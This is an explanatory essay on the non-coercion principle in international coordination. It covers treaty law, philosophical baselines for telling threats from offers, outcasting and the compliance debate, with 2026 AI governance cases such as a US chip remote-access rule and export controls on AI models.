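# Non-coercion and voluntary participation in international coordination on transformative technology

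## What non-coercion means for an international body

International bodies help states coordinate on matters that no state can manage alone, such as nuclear material or the climate. A body follows a principle of non-coercion when states take part by choice and the body has no power to make them comply. How much this principle rules out depends on whether an agency that finds a state breaking an agreement may do anything except report the breach.

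The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, may do somewhat more. Under the IAEA Statute, the 1956 treaty that created the agency, its board calls on a state that breaks the rules to correct the breach, and reports the breach to all members and to the United Nations. If the state fails to act within a reasonable time, the board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for supplied materials back, and the members may suspend the state's rights of membership. The agency cannot fine the state or send soldiers. *IAEA safeguards sanctions*, by Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, observes that the measures above are practically the only formal ones.

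"Non-coercion doctrine" is a label for a family of such rules, which vary in strength. It has no fixed legal meaning, and no treaty sets out a doctrine by that name. The weak form bars a body from using armed force. The middle form also bars binding orders, which a state must obey whether or not it agrees with them. The strong form bars penalties as well. The IAEA meets only the weak form, because its board can order other members to stop assisting a violator, and a state's membership rights can be suspended as a penalty.

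### Consent, non-parties and the ban on force

All three forms start from sovereignty, the principle that each state governs its own territory and has no government above it. The United Nations Charter of 1945 bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members. A treaty therefore binds only the states that consent to it. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that codifies treaty law, a state consents by signature, ratification or some other agreed act, and must perform its obligations in good faith once the treaty enters into force. A state that has not joined, called a non-party (or "third State" in the Convention), has no duties under the treaty unless it expressly accepts them in writing.

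A treaty rule can still bind states outside the treaty if it becomes custom, a general practice that states accept as law. Custom usually forms slowly, so it offers little help with a technology that changes every few months.

A treaty is void if one state obtained another's consent through an unlawful threat or use of force. The Convention has no equivalent article on economic pressure, so under its text a state that signs to avoid losing trade has still consented.

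Article 2(4) of the UN Charter extends the ban on force well beyond treaty-making. It prohibits members from threatening or using force against any state's territory or political independence. The main exceptions are self-defence and action authorised by the UN Security Council, a body of fifteen states. Once the Council has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order all UN members to apply sanctions, such as cutting trade or transport links. If sanctions fall short, it can turn to military action. Members have agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions. No other body can order such measures worldwide. The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, can only recommend them.

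A substantive Council decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. In practice, the Council cannot act against any of the five or against a state that one of them chooses to protect.

### The powers a body can hold

The table below lists an international body's powers roughly in order of how much pressure they put on a state, and shows which powers each form of the doctrine permits.

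| Power | What the body does | Weak form | Middle form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene | Brings states together to talk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advise | Issues findings and recommendations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set standards | Writes rules for conduct or products | Yes, even mandatory ones | Optional standards only | Optional standards only |
| Inspect | Visits sites and checks records | Yes, even on demand | On terms the state has accepted | On terms the state has accepted |
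| Certify | Vouches that a state or company meets a standard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish breaches | Names the states that break the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold benefits | Keeps aid, technology or market access from violators or outsiders | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Penalise | Imposes fines or suspends rights | Yes | Only penalties the treaty fixes in advance | No |
| Use force | Takes military action | No | No | No |

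In AI, international bodies already use the milder powers of convening, advising and setting standards. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the UN convened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and that on the opening day the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave advice in a preliminary report on the technology's risks and benefits. Standards come mostly from two non-governmental organisations, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which have run a joint AI committee since 2017. K4D's *Shaping the Future of AI* classes their standards as a voluntary mechanism, much like a non-binding agreement.

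An international AI body could do much of what people want from it through voluntary participation. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering forty-nine proposals for new organisations, sorts them by purpose into seven models, including scientific consensus-building, joint research and the distribution of benefits. Only one of the seven, the enforcement of standards or restrictions, relies mainly on compulsion, so even a strict non-coercion rule would leave most of these functions intact. The rule would start to matter when a body has to stop a state from doing something the state wants to do.

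The weak form rules out only the last row of the table. The middle form is harder to place because several rows include things a body can either request or order, such as access to a site. A duty that a state accepted in the treaty is not an order from the body, even if the state later regrets it. A penalty also need not involve an order. Under both the UN Charter and the IAEA Statute, for example, a member that falls two years behind with its dues loses its vote unless the other members excuse it. Such a rule is compatible with the middle form but not with the strong form.

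A proposal for policing an AI treaty shows where the lines would fall. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers what a verifier, the body that checks compliance, should do when it sees ambiguous signs of a violation. The options escalate. The verifier could:

- request clarifications;
- carry out a focused investigation;
- demand more intrusive checks, narrowly applied;
- demand a temporary pause of a computing cluster, the mass of linked chips on which developers train and run large models;
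- impose partial penalties.

A body under the weak form could use all five. Under the middle form, the two demands become requests unless the treaty already obliges states to meet them. The strong form also rules out the penalties, leaving a verifier that can make requests, observe and publish its findings.

Withholding benefits is the disputed case. Whether a cut-off counts as a penalty depends on the baseline used to measure the state's loss, which could be what the state had, what it expected or what others owed it. A state that never qualified for a benefit seems to lose nothing when others withhold it, but a state that built its power stations around a promised fuel supply loses a great deal if that supply is cut off.

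### Joining, obligation and enforcement

The word "voluntary" causes confusion in this field because it can mean that a state is free to stay out of an agreement, that it has no legal duty once it joins, or that nobody will make it comply. An agreement can be voluntary in one of these senses and not in the others.

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is the standard example of confusion between voluntary participation, legal obligation and enforcement. States were free to stay out, but those that joined took on legal duties they must fulfil, although the agreement has no machinery to enforce them. The international lawyer Richard Falk described the agreement as "voluntary", and Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, called it "essentially a statement of good intentions", partly because it had no sanctions. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal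 Character of the Paris Agreement*, replied that both had confused separate questions.

In a treaty, "shall" generally marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation. Governments care about the difference. The last issue they settled in the Paris climate negotiations concerned a "shall" that had entered the text by mistake and turned a recommendation into an obligation.

Enforcement can also exist where there is no legal duty. Bodansky points to a United States law that provides for trade sanctions against states that "diminish the effectiveness" of an international conservation programme, whether or not they have broken any legal rule. A government that imposes such sanctions needs no order from the Security Council, since it is restricting its own trade.

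According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), 191 states have voluntarily joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they must accept binding limits on weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty is enforced mainly through IAEA reports and the authority of the Security Council, so the power to punish violations lies largely outside the agency that inspects for them.

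Where a treaty creates no agency, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* still lets the parties respond to a material breach, roughly a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties may unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or among all parties. A party that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position. A pact under which rivals all hold back from building a dangerous technology would probably meet that last test, since one defector changes the risk for all the rest. But the remedy is awkward because it frees the other parties to do what the treaty was meant to prevent.

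The non-coercion doctrine is narrower than the word "voluntary" suggests. Treaty law already protects the choice to join, and the doctrine limits only what the body itself may do afterwards. A body can therefore satisfy even the doctrine's strong form while its members remain legally bound and individual governments punish violators on their own.

### Why transformative technology sharpens the problem

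*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) defines transformative change as "practically irreversible change" in certain trajectories of human life and progress. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons also qualify because they permanently changed how great powers weigh the consequences of war.

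Nuclear weapons transformed one domain, while electricity reached nearly every part of life. The paper therefore distinguishes three levels of impact for AI: "narrowly transformative", like nuclear weapons; "transformative", like electricity; and "radically transformative", for change as extreme as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky's earlier definition, from 2016, was stricter and reserved "transformative AI" for systems that bring about a transition at least comparable to those revolutions.

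A body that cannot compel states can publicize a breach or withdraw benefits, but these measures work slowly. They suit a breach that the state can later reverse, such as a late report or an undeclared store of material, and are much weaker against a single step that nobody can undo.

The potential gains from AI add to the difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may see very large gains in developing AI and in cheating on an agreement to limit it. Its threat model includes states that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating verification. These are planning assumptions, not observed cases, but if they are even roughly right, suspending a state's vote or technical aid would hardly affect its decision whether to comply.

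Cross-border harm is another problem for a voluntary body. A contributor to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues for a treaty-based AI organisation largely on the grounds that the technology does not stop at national frontiers. Because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, the harm can come from non-parties as well as from members that fail to comply. An accident or attack involving a non-party's systems could injure every member, and in the meantime the non-party benefits from whatever safety the members' restraint provides.

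AI was advancing quickly in late 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs. The UN's scientific panel had already warned in July that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities.

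Three days after the proof, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November he told the Security Council that cooperation meant common baselines for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. These requests for standards and verification go beyond convening and advising, but they leave open who would act if a state failed the checks. Only the Security Council could order other states to respond, and the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, can each veto such an order.

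## Where inducement ends and coercion begins

An agency that supplies reactor fuel only to states that admit its inspectors may be making an offer or a threat, depending on the baseline used to judge the proposal. The wording cannot settle which it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that a robber or a company selling a life-saving drug could say "your money or your life." Philosophers have therefore argued over which baseline is right.

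### Threats, offers and the choice of baseline

The American philosopher Robert Nozick set the terms of the modern debate in a 1969 essay, "Coercion". On a slightly simplified version of his account, P coerces Q into not doing A when all of these conditions hold:

1. P wants Q not to choose A.
2. P communicates something to Q.
3. The message is that if Q does A, P will bring about a result that makes A less attractive to Q than holding back.
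4. Q finds this credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q holds back partly to make the threatened result less likely.

Nozick's account of coercion requires a demand. A supplier that stops exporting for its own reasons, and would not resume no matter what the buyer did, does not coerce the buyer, even if it ruins the buyer. The account also requires success, so sanctions that a government defies would be only attempted coercion. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that many theorists drop the success condition outside debates about consent and blame, and treat coercion as a technique that can fail. That reading suits a rule for international bodies better, because a body can control what it threatens but not how a state reacts.

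A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not. Nozick called the baseline the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can refer to what people predict or to what they have a right to. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does A. This is an offer relative to what usually happens, because the slave gains, but a threat relative to what morality requires, which is no beating at all.

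Nozick used the baseline the recipient prefers when the two diverge. This gives the right answer for the slave but would work badly in diplomacy, where governments often disagree about what they owe one another and each prefers the baseline that favours it. The philosopher Michael Gorr went further and wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, on Gorr's view, a utility coerces customers when it cuts them off for not paying, because they would prefer free electricity.

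Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), still the standard treatment, defines coercion partly in moral terms. He argues that a proposal is coercive only if the proposer threatens to make the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating a right, and the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. Whether a choice is reasonable depends partly on what is demanded. A threatened beating can leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but it would not excuse murder.

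Wertheimer developed this account from court cases, and it suits courts, which have to decide whether a contract is binding or a confession is admissible. But if a non-coercion doctrine counts only wrongful threats as coercion, a body that imposes a deserved penalty coerces nobody, and the rule "do not coerce" means only "do not act wrongly", which no institution would dispute. Kiener explains that critics of moralised accounts think a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing the gunman, and doing so legitimately. A doctrine that limits a body's powers needs this broader sense of coercion, which lets people call a measure coercive and still think it justified.

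Two other proposals set the baseline without appealing to morality. Harry Frankfurt observed that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, yet has only made them a poorer offer. *Coercion* (2026), a set of lecture notes on his argument, calls his alternative the "subtraction baseline", which is roughly what would happen if the proposer took no part. David Zimmerman added that if an employer offers starvation wages to people stranded on an island, and also stops them from building boats, the fair comparison is with what they could have got without the employer's interference.

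Suppose a supplier state has sold reactor fuel to a buyer for ten years. The contract ran out last month, and everybody assumed the supplier would renew it. The supplier now says it will renew only if the buyer admits inspectors.

| Baseline | The buyer's position if it refuses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer had and expected: another year of fuel | Worse | Threat |
| What the buyer was legally owed: nothing, once the contract ended | No worse | Offer |
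| What would happen if the supplier took no part (Frankfurt): no fuel | No worse | Offer |
| What the buyer could get elsewhere without the supplier's interference (Zimmerman) | Worse, if the supplier has blocked its rivals | Coercive offer |

If the contract had five years left to run, the legal baseline would also make the proposal a threat. Wertheimer's moral baseline is harder to apply, because one could argue that the supplier owes the fuel anyway if hospitals depend on the power. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), lecture notes on his book, gives the case of a man who will rescue a drowning swimmer for ten thousand dollars. His proposal is an offer when compared with leaving the swimmer to drown, but a threat if he has a duty to rescue. Wertheimer thought that some cases of this kind have no single right answer, and that one has to choose a baseline and say so.

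### What the law counts as coercion

International law defines coercion much more narrowly. Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties denies legal effect to a signature obtained by threatening the negotiator personally, and Article 52 voids a treaty procured by force in breach of the UN Charter. The standard illustration of both comes from March 1939, when German leaders in Berlin bullied the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, into signing away his country's independence while threatening to bomb Prague.

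Article 52 applies something like a moral baseline, because only unlawful force voids a treaty. A peace treaty that an aggressor signs after losing to states acting in self-defence therefore remains valid.

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which voids treaties procured by force, nearly covered economic pressure as well. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the text, had considered whether "force" should include acts such as threatening to strangle a country's economy, and had left the question to later interpretation of the Charter. At the Vienna conference of 1968 and 1969, nineteen states, most of them African and Asian, proposed defining force to include economic and political pressure. Many had recently been colonies and had signed unequal bargains. Western governments replied that nobody could say where such pressure began,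 and that any state unhappy with a treaty could then claim it had signed under duress. The sponsors agreed not to press their amendment to a vote, and the conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning the use of military, political or economic pressure to coerce a state into a treaty. The declaration is annexed to the conference's Final Act, outside the Convention, and does not make any treaty void.

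The objection about vagueness had some merit. Nearly all treaties involve unequal bargaining power, and neither the amendment nor the declaration provided a baseline for distinguishing coercion from hard bargaining. The UN General Assembly's Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970 forbids states to use economic, political or other measures to coerce another state into subordinating its sovereign rights, but it does not define "coerce" either.

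The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, came closer to an answer in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The Court held that a state intervenes unlawfully when it uses coercion on matters that another state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and it called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention. It found that the United States had clearly done this by arming and training the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

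Nicaragua also complained of economic measures. The United States ended aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut its sugar import quota by 90 per cent in 1983 and imposed a full trade embargo in May 1985. The Court said it could not regard these measures as a breach of the rule against intervention, and gave almost no reasons.

In the same judgment, however, the Court found that the embargo broke a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation that the two countries had signed in 1956. It said that a state without such a commitment need not continue trade for longer than it sees fit. It was more lenient about ending aid, because aid is voluntary and stopping it could breach the treaty only in exceptional circumstances. The legality of each economic measure therefore depended on the United States' obligations to Nicaragua, and hardly at all on how much harm the measure did. The Court ruled only on the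 measures before it, so one could still argue that a harsher measure, such as cutting off food to a country that cannot feed itself, would count as intervention.

The European Union adopted a wider definition in Regulation 2023/2675, which lets it retaliate against economic pressure. Under the regulation, a non-EU country engages in economic coercion when it interferes in the legitimate sovereign choices of the EU or a member state by applying or threatening a measure affecting trade or investment to make them adopt, change or drop a particular act. To judge a case, the EU weighs the measure's severity, any pattern of interference, how far the measure encroaches on sovereignty, whether the other country has an internationally recognised concern, and whether that country first tried in good faith to settle the matter.

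This definition depends on a measure's purpose. It covers a tariff with a demand attached, even if the country imposing it had every right to do so, but not the same tariff imposed simply to protect domestic steelmakers. It therefore covers much that the Court tolerated in 1986. But it only governs when the EU may respond, and other states have not agreed to be judged by it.

### Outcasting

International bodies seldom have armies or police, so they exert pressure mostly by withholding benefits from states that break the rules. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) named this practice. The paper responds to an old complaint that international law is not really law because no international police force enforces it. It argues that this complaint takes the modern state as the only model, since medieval Iceland enforced its rules through outlawry and the Catholic Church enforced canon law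 through excommunication, both without a police force. Most international regimes work in a similar way, setting the rules and relying on their members to exclude violators.

Members of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates the world's mail, may stop exchanging mail with a country that refuses to let their mail pass through its territory. In the World Trade Organization, a state that wins a dispute can get permission to withdraw trade concessions from the loser if the loser does not comply. Ozone treaties and financial blacklists also work by exclusion.

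Hathaway and Shapiro themselves regard outcasting as coercion, arguing that the coercion behind a law need not be violent and may consist of "the threat of exclusion". They wanted to show that international law has real enforcement, which requires only that exclusion change behaviour. But an effect on behaviour does not show whether exclusion makes a state worse off than it was entitled to be, since a withheld benefit and a fine of equal value give a state the same incentive.

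They also draw a distinction that is more helpful here. In "in kind" outcasting, members withhold the same sort of benefit that the violator withheld from them, as with the mail. In other cases, they withhold a different sort of benefit. For example, a United States law threatens trade sanctions against countries that undermine a conservation programme, and those sanctions would take away trade that the programme never provided.

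A state that loses its postal links after blocking other people's mail ends up roughly where it would have been if it had never joined. It knew the condition when it joined, and the benefit existed only because members had agreed to it. By contrast, a state that loses its fish exports because of its whaling policy has lost something it had independently. By most of the baselines above, the trade sanction is more coercive, even if losing mail does more harm. The distinction is less clear when ordinary life depends so heavily on a regime that no state could manage outside it, as is arguably now true of the postal system.

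Hathaway and Shapiro write that the limits of outcasting include its dependence on the benefits of cooperation and its tendency to favour the powerful over the weak. A body without much to offer cannot outcast anyone, and excluding a large economy may hurt the members more than the violator.

### Aid, refusals and supply cut-offs

Ending aid is usually the easiest practical case. A donor that stops paying and demands nothing has made no proposal, so it has not coerced the recipient. If it sets a condition for resuming, it has made a proposal, but a recipient that refuses is left with no less than it was owed, unless the donor had promised the money for a fixed term. Ending support for a clinic programme halfway through a course of treatment is a harder case, because the donor's earlier aid left the patients with no alternative.

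Refusing outsiders a technology they never had looks even less like coercion. A state without access to a powerful AI model loses nothing when a group of countries offers that access only to members, as several proposals for an international AI agency would have them do. The refusal looks more like coercion if it breaks an earlier promise. Parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty undertook to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, so a party in good standing that meets a refusal can say that it was owed more. On Zimmerman's argument, the refusal also looks more coercive if the members prevent everyone else from supplying the technology, because the outsider is then in the position of the islander who may not build a boat.

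A cut-off is different when the user has come to depend on the supply. The user has let other options lapse because the supply seemed secure, and the supplier may have encouraged this. Notice matters a great deal, because a user with an hour's warning has no options, while a year's warning gives it time to look elsewhere and can turn the cut-off into an ordinary change of terms.

### The chip rule of November 2026

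The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. By 2026, Chinese companies could not freely buy the chips, but they could still rent time on them in data centres in third countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026).

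The rule works by controlling the supply of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring covered chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo or in Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. The licence requirement applies worldwide, including when the chips are built into foreign-made equipment or their use later changes. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions".

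The rule is better described as denial than as coercion of China, because it is meant to make something impossible and contains no demand. Neither the Chinese government nor a Chinese company can end the restriction by changing a policy, so the rule does not meet Nozick's first condition or the EU's requirement that a measure aim at a particular act. If Washington later offered to relax the rule in exchange for, say, Chinese acceptance of inspections, whether that offer was coercive would depend on whether it was compared with China's situation before or after the rule.

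A data-centre operator in Malaysia, by contrast, must get a licence, drop its Chinese customers or risk its future supply of American chips. This is a conditional threat of the kind Nozick described, aimed at companies in countries that are not parties to the dispute. The rule also newly requires licences for direct chip shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

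How much the Chinese companies lost depends on what they were entitled to before. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) had already treated chips destined for China-headquartered firms in other countries as requiring a licence. On the government's view, remote access was a way around this existing restriction, and closing it took away nothing anyone had a right to. But the users did have access, and some presumably made plans that relied on it. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements "significant but contestable". If those arrangements were lawful, the cut-off looks more like the loss of an established supply.

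### A voluntary framework next to an export order

In June 2026 the US government invited AI companies to let it examine their most capable models before release. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the outcome a de facto licensing system and notes that the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Although this case involves a government and companies, it bears directly on voluntary international bodies because the request came from a party that also had the power to punish.

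Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, told agencies to design the framework within 60 days. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), would let developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The same section rules out reading the order as authorizing mandatory licensing. A commentary in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute anyway. On paper, then, a developer that declined to give access would keep everything it was entitled to.

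On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different power. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, it invoked national security export controls against two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards, and disputed that the finding justified a recall. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day.

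On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Broad release had to wait for the administration's approval, which news reports dated to 8 July.

Two publications question whether OpenAI's choice was voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, similarly calls the programme an involuntary licensing regime in practice.

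This case easily meets several of Nozick's conditions. The government wanted OpenAI to hold back a general release, OpenAI held back, and after 12 June any threat of an export order would have been credible. Communication of a threat is harder to establish, because no official has publicly linked a refusal to an export order. OpenAI may have feared one, but it may also have wanted good relations with a large customer, or have shared some of the security concerns.

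The Center for American Progress goes further and says that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests. This fits the June order poorly, because on 12 June the agencies still had seven weeks to design the framework, so Anthropic could not yet have refused to join it. The company also says that it had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards before launch. It is more plausible that an order issued for another reason changed the consequences companies might face for later refusals. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the same possibility more cautiously, suggesting that Congress consider how the Anthropic order affects industry compliance.

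A later comment by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the review of another model, Astra, fits either reading. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, he noted that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

If an official had made the threat aloud, the government could have replied that export controls were lawful, so nobody stood to lose anything they had a right to keep. But on some moralised accounts, as Kiener describes them, a lawful act becomes an illegitimate threat when someone ties it to an unrelated demand, as when a blackmailer demands money for not reporting a real crime. This test would allow export controls against a dangerous model, but not against a safe model in retaliation for its developer declining a voluntary review.

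### A working test

These accounts and cases suggest four questions, to be asked in order:

1. **Is there force, or a threat of force?** If so, the measure is coercive.
2. **Is there a demand?** If the target could not avoid or end the measure by doing anything, the measure is denial. It may still coerce an intermediary who does have a choice.
3. **Would refusal leave the target worse off than the baseline?** Start with what law, treaty or contract entitles the target to. Where these are silent, use what it had and had reasonably come to rely on, allowing for any notice it received. Add back any alternatives that the proposer has blocked. A benefit that an agreement created on stated conditions lapses when the target breaks those conditions, so its loss does not count.
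4. **Is the loss serious enough that a government could not reasonably accept it?** If not, the measure is pressure and falls short of coercion.

If the answer to each of the last three questions is yes, the measure is coercive, but not necessarily unlawful or wrong. This test is stricter than the Court's approach in 1986 because it gives weight to reliance, while the law gives it almost none. It is more lenient than the strong form of the non-coercion doctrine, which would bar a body from suspending a violator's vote even though the vote exists only under the treaty.

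Under this test, the fuel supplier's sudden demand for inspectors is coercive if the buyer would lose power without the fuel, because ten years of deliveries have led the buyer to rely on it. The demand is not coercive if the supplier gives the buyer enough notice to find another source. If a treaty had promised fuel only to inspected states from the beginning, cutting off a member for expelling the inspectors would not be coercive.

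Unspoken threats remain hard to assess because the second question depends on finding a demand and the consequence attached to it, and a powerful state rarely needs to state either. Small members of a voluntary AI body might accept every recommendation because its largest member controls their chip supply, and no document would show that this was the reason.

Disputed entitlements are also a problem for the test, as with the remote-access arrangements that the chip rule ended. In these cases the test only changes the question from whether a measure was coercive to whether the earlier arrangement was lawful, which a court could at least decide.

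The hardest cases involve desperate need. Joel Feinberg, another philosopher of law, held that an offer can coerce when refusing it would be unbearable, even if the person making it did nothing to cause the need. On his view, if a group of countries had the only AI system able to stop an epidemic and shared it only with states that accepted their rules, they would be coercing the other states. Under the test above, this is an offer unless the baseline includes a duty to rescue, and states have never agreed on how far such a duty extends.

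## The case for consent and the case against it

Governments that set up an international body can choose whether to give it the power to coerce members. The five main arguments against doing so concern legitimacy, compliance, participation, the concentration of power and the risk of war. Critics reply that states keep voluntary agreements mostly when the agreements require little of them, and that some technologies can harm people who never agreed to anything.

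### Legitimacy, and whose consent counts

The argument from legitimacy builds on the rule that a treaty binds only the states that accept it:

1. A body has rightful power over a state only as far as the state has accepted that power.
2. A state that joins accepts the duties in the treaty and no others.
3. Therefore a body that forces a member to do more, or forces a non-party to do anything, acts without right.

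A state can agree in advance to penalties, or even to obey future orders, as UN members did with the Security Council. The argument for consent therefore rules out only compulsion that a state never agreed to.

Critics doubt that a state's acceptance is enough in the first place:

1. Consent matters because the people who bear the consequences have agreed to them.
2. Governments consent to treaties, and many governments do not answer to their people.
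3. Therefore a government's signature, or its refusal, may carry little of the authority that consent is supposed to give.

Chayes and Chayes (1993) concede part of this in *On Compliance*, the best-known defence of voluntary compliance. They note that a government sometimes signs a human rights treaty to appease a constituency at home or abroad, with little intention of carrying it out.

But the objection weakens the government's authority without giving any to the international body, which nobody in the country elected either. When such a body cuts off trade, ordinary people usually suffer before their rulers do. So at most, a government's refusal deserves less respect when it exposes its own population to danger.

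### Management or enforcement

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers, expanded their 1993 paper into a book, *The New Sovereignty*, in 1995. Their critics call them and like-minded scholars the managerial school, because they treat a breach as a problem to manage:

1. States have a general tendency to keep the treaties they sign.
2. Most breaches come from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity or the time that change takes, and few from a decision to cheat.
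3. Clearer rules, assistance and open discussion remedy these causes better than sanctions do.
4. Therefore a body should help states comply and should rarely punish them.

Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove the first premise by counting. That would require weighing Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They support the premise indirectly, arguing that a state need not sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and that years of negotiation help it work out what those interests are. Once the treaty is in force, they argue, officials follow it by routine because recalculating the costs and benefits of every rule takes effort.

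A survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane is cited as evidence that few breaches are deliberate. Keohane reviewed two hundred years of US foreign relations and found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required members to report each year how much they consumed of one group of these chemicals, the CFCs. Four years after the signing, only about half had reported fully. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that lacked the technical knowledge to collect the data, and fining them would not have provided that knowledge.

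The two lawyers allow coercion in "egregious cases", but they regard sanctions as "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy". They would rather make a state explain itself, in public and in private, until it runs out of excuses and must either comply or openly flout the rule.

They think this worked on the Soviet Union, which built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of the country. The United States pressed the Soviet government for years, until it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. However, the United States had also linked the dispute to progress on future arms agreements, which comes close to a penalty.

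The rival enforcement school accepts that compliance is good and punishment rare, but denies that this makes punishment unnecessary. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare treaties with school orchestras. A school board member counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras which have lost three quarters of their rehearsals play as accurately as those in a neighbouring district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may simply have switched to easier music. States choose their treaties too, so a clean record may only mean that they chose easy ones:

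1. The depth of a treaty is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.
2. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating while the others comply.
3. A state tempted to cheat keeps the treaty only if it expects the punishment to cost at least as much as it would gain.
4. Therefore deep treaties need strong enforcement, and good compliance with shallow ones is no evidence to the contrary.

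They illustrate this with two states that each tax the other's goods at 100 per cent and agree to lower their tariffs. If one cheats, the other goes back to the full tariff for *T* periods. In a model of this kind, the treaty holds when

*G* ≤ *B*(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Here *G* is the one-off gain from cheating, *B* is the treaty's value to the state in each period, and δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. With δ at 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. As the cuts get deeper, *G* grows faster than *B*. Under permanent punishment the cheater loses nineteen times *B*, and even that cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent.

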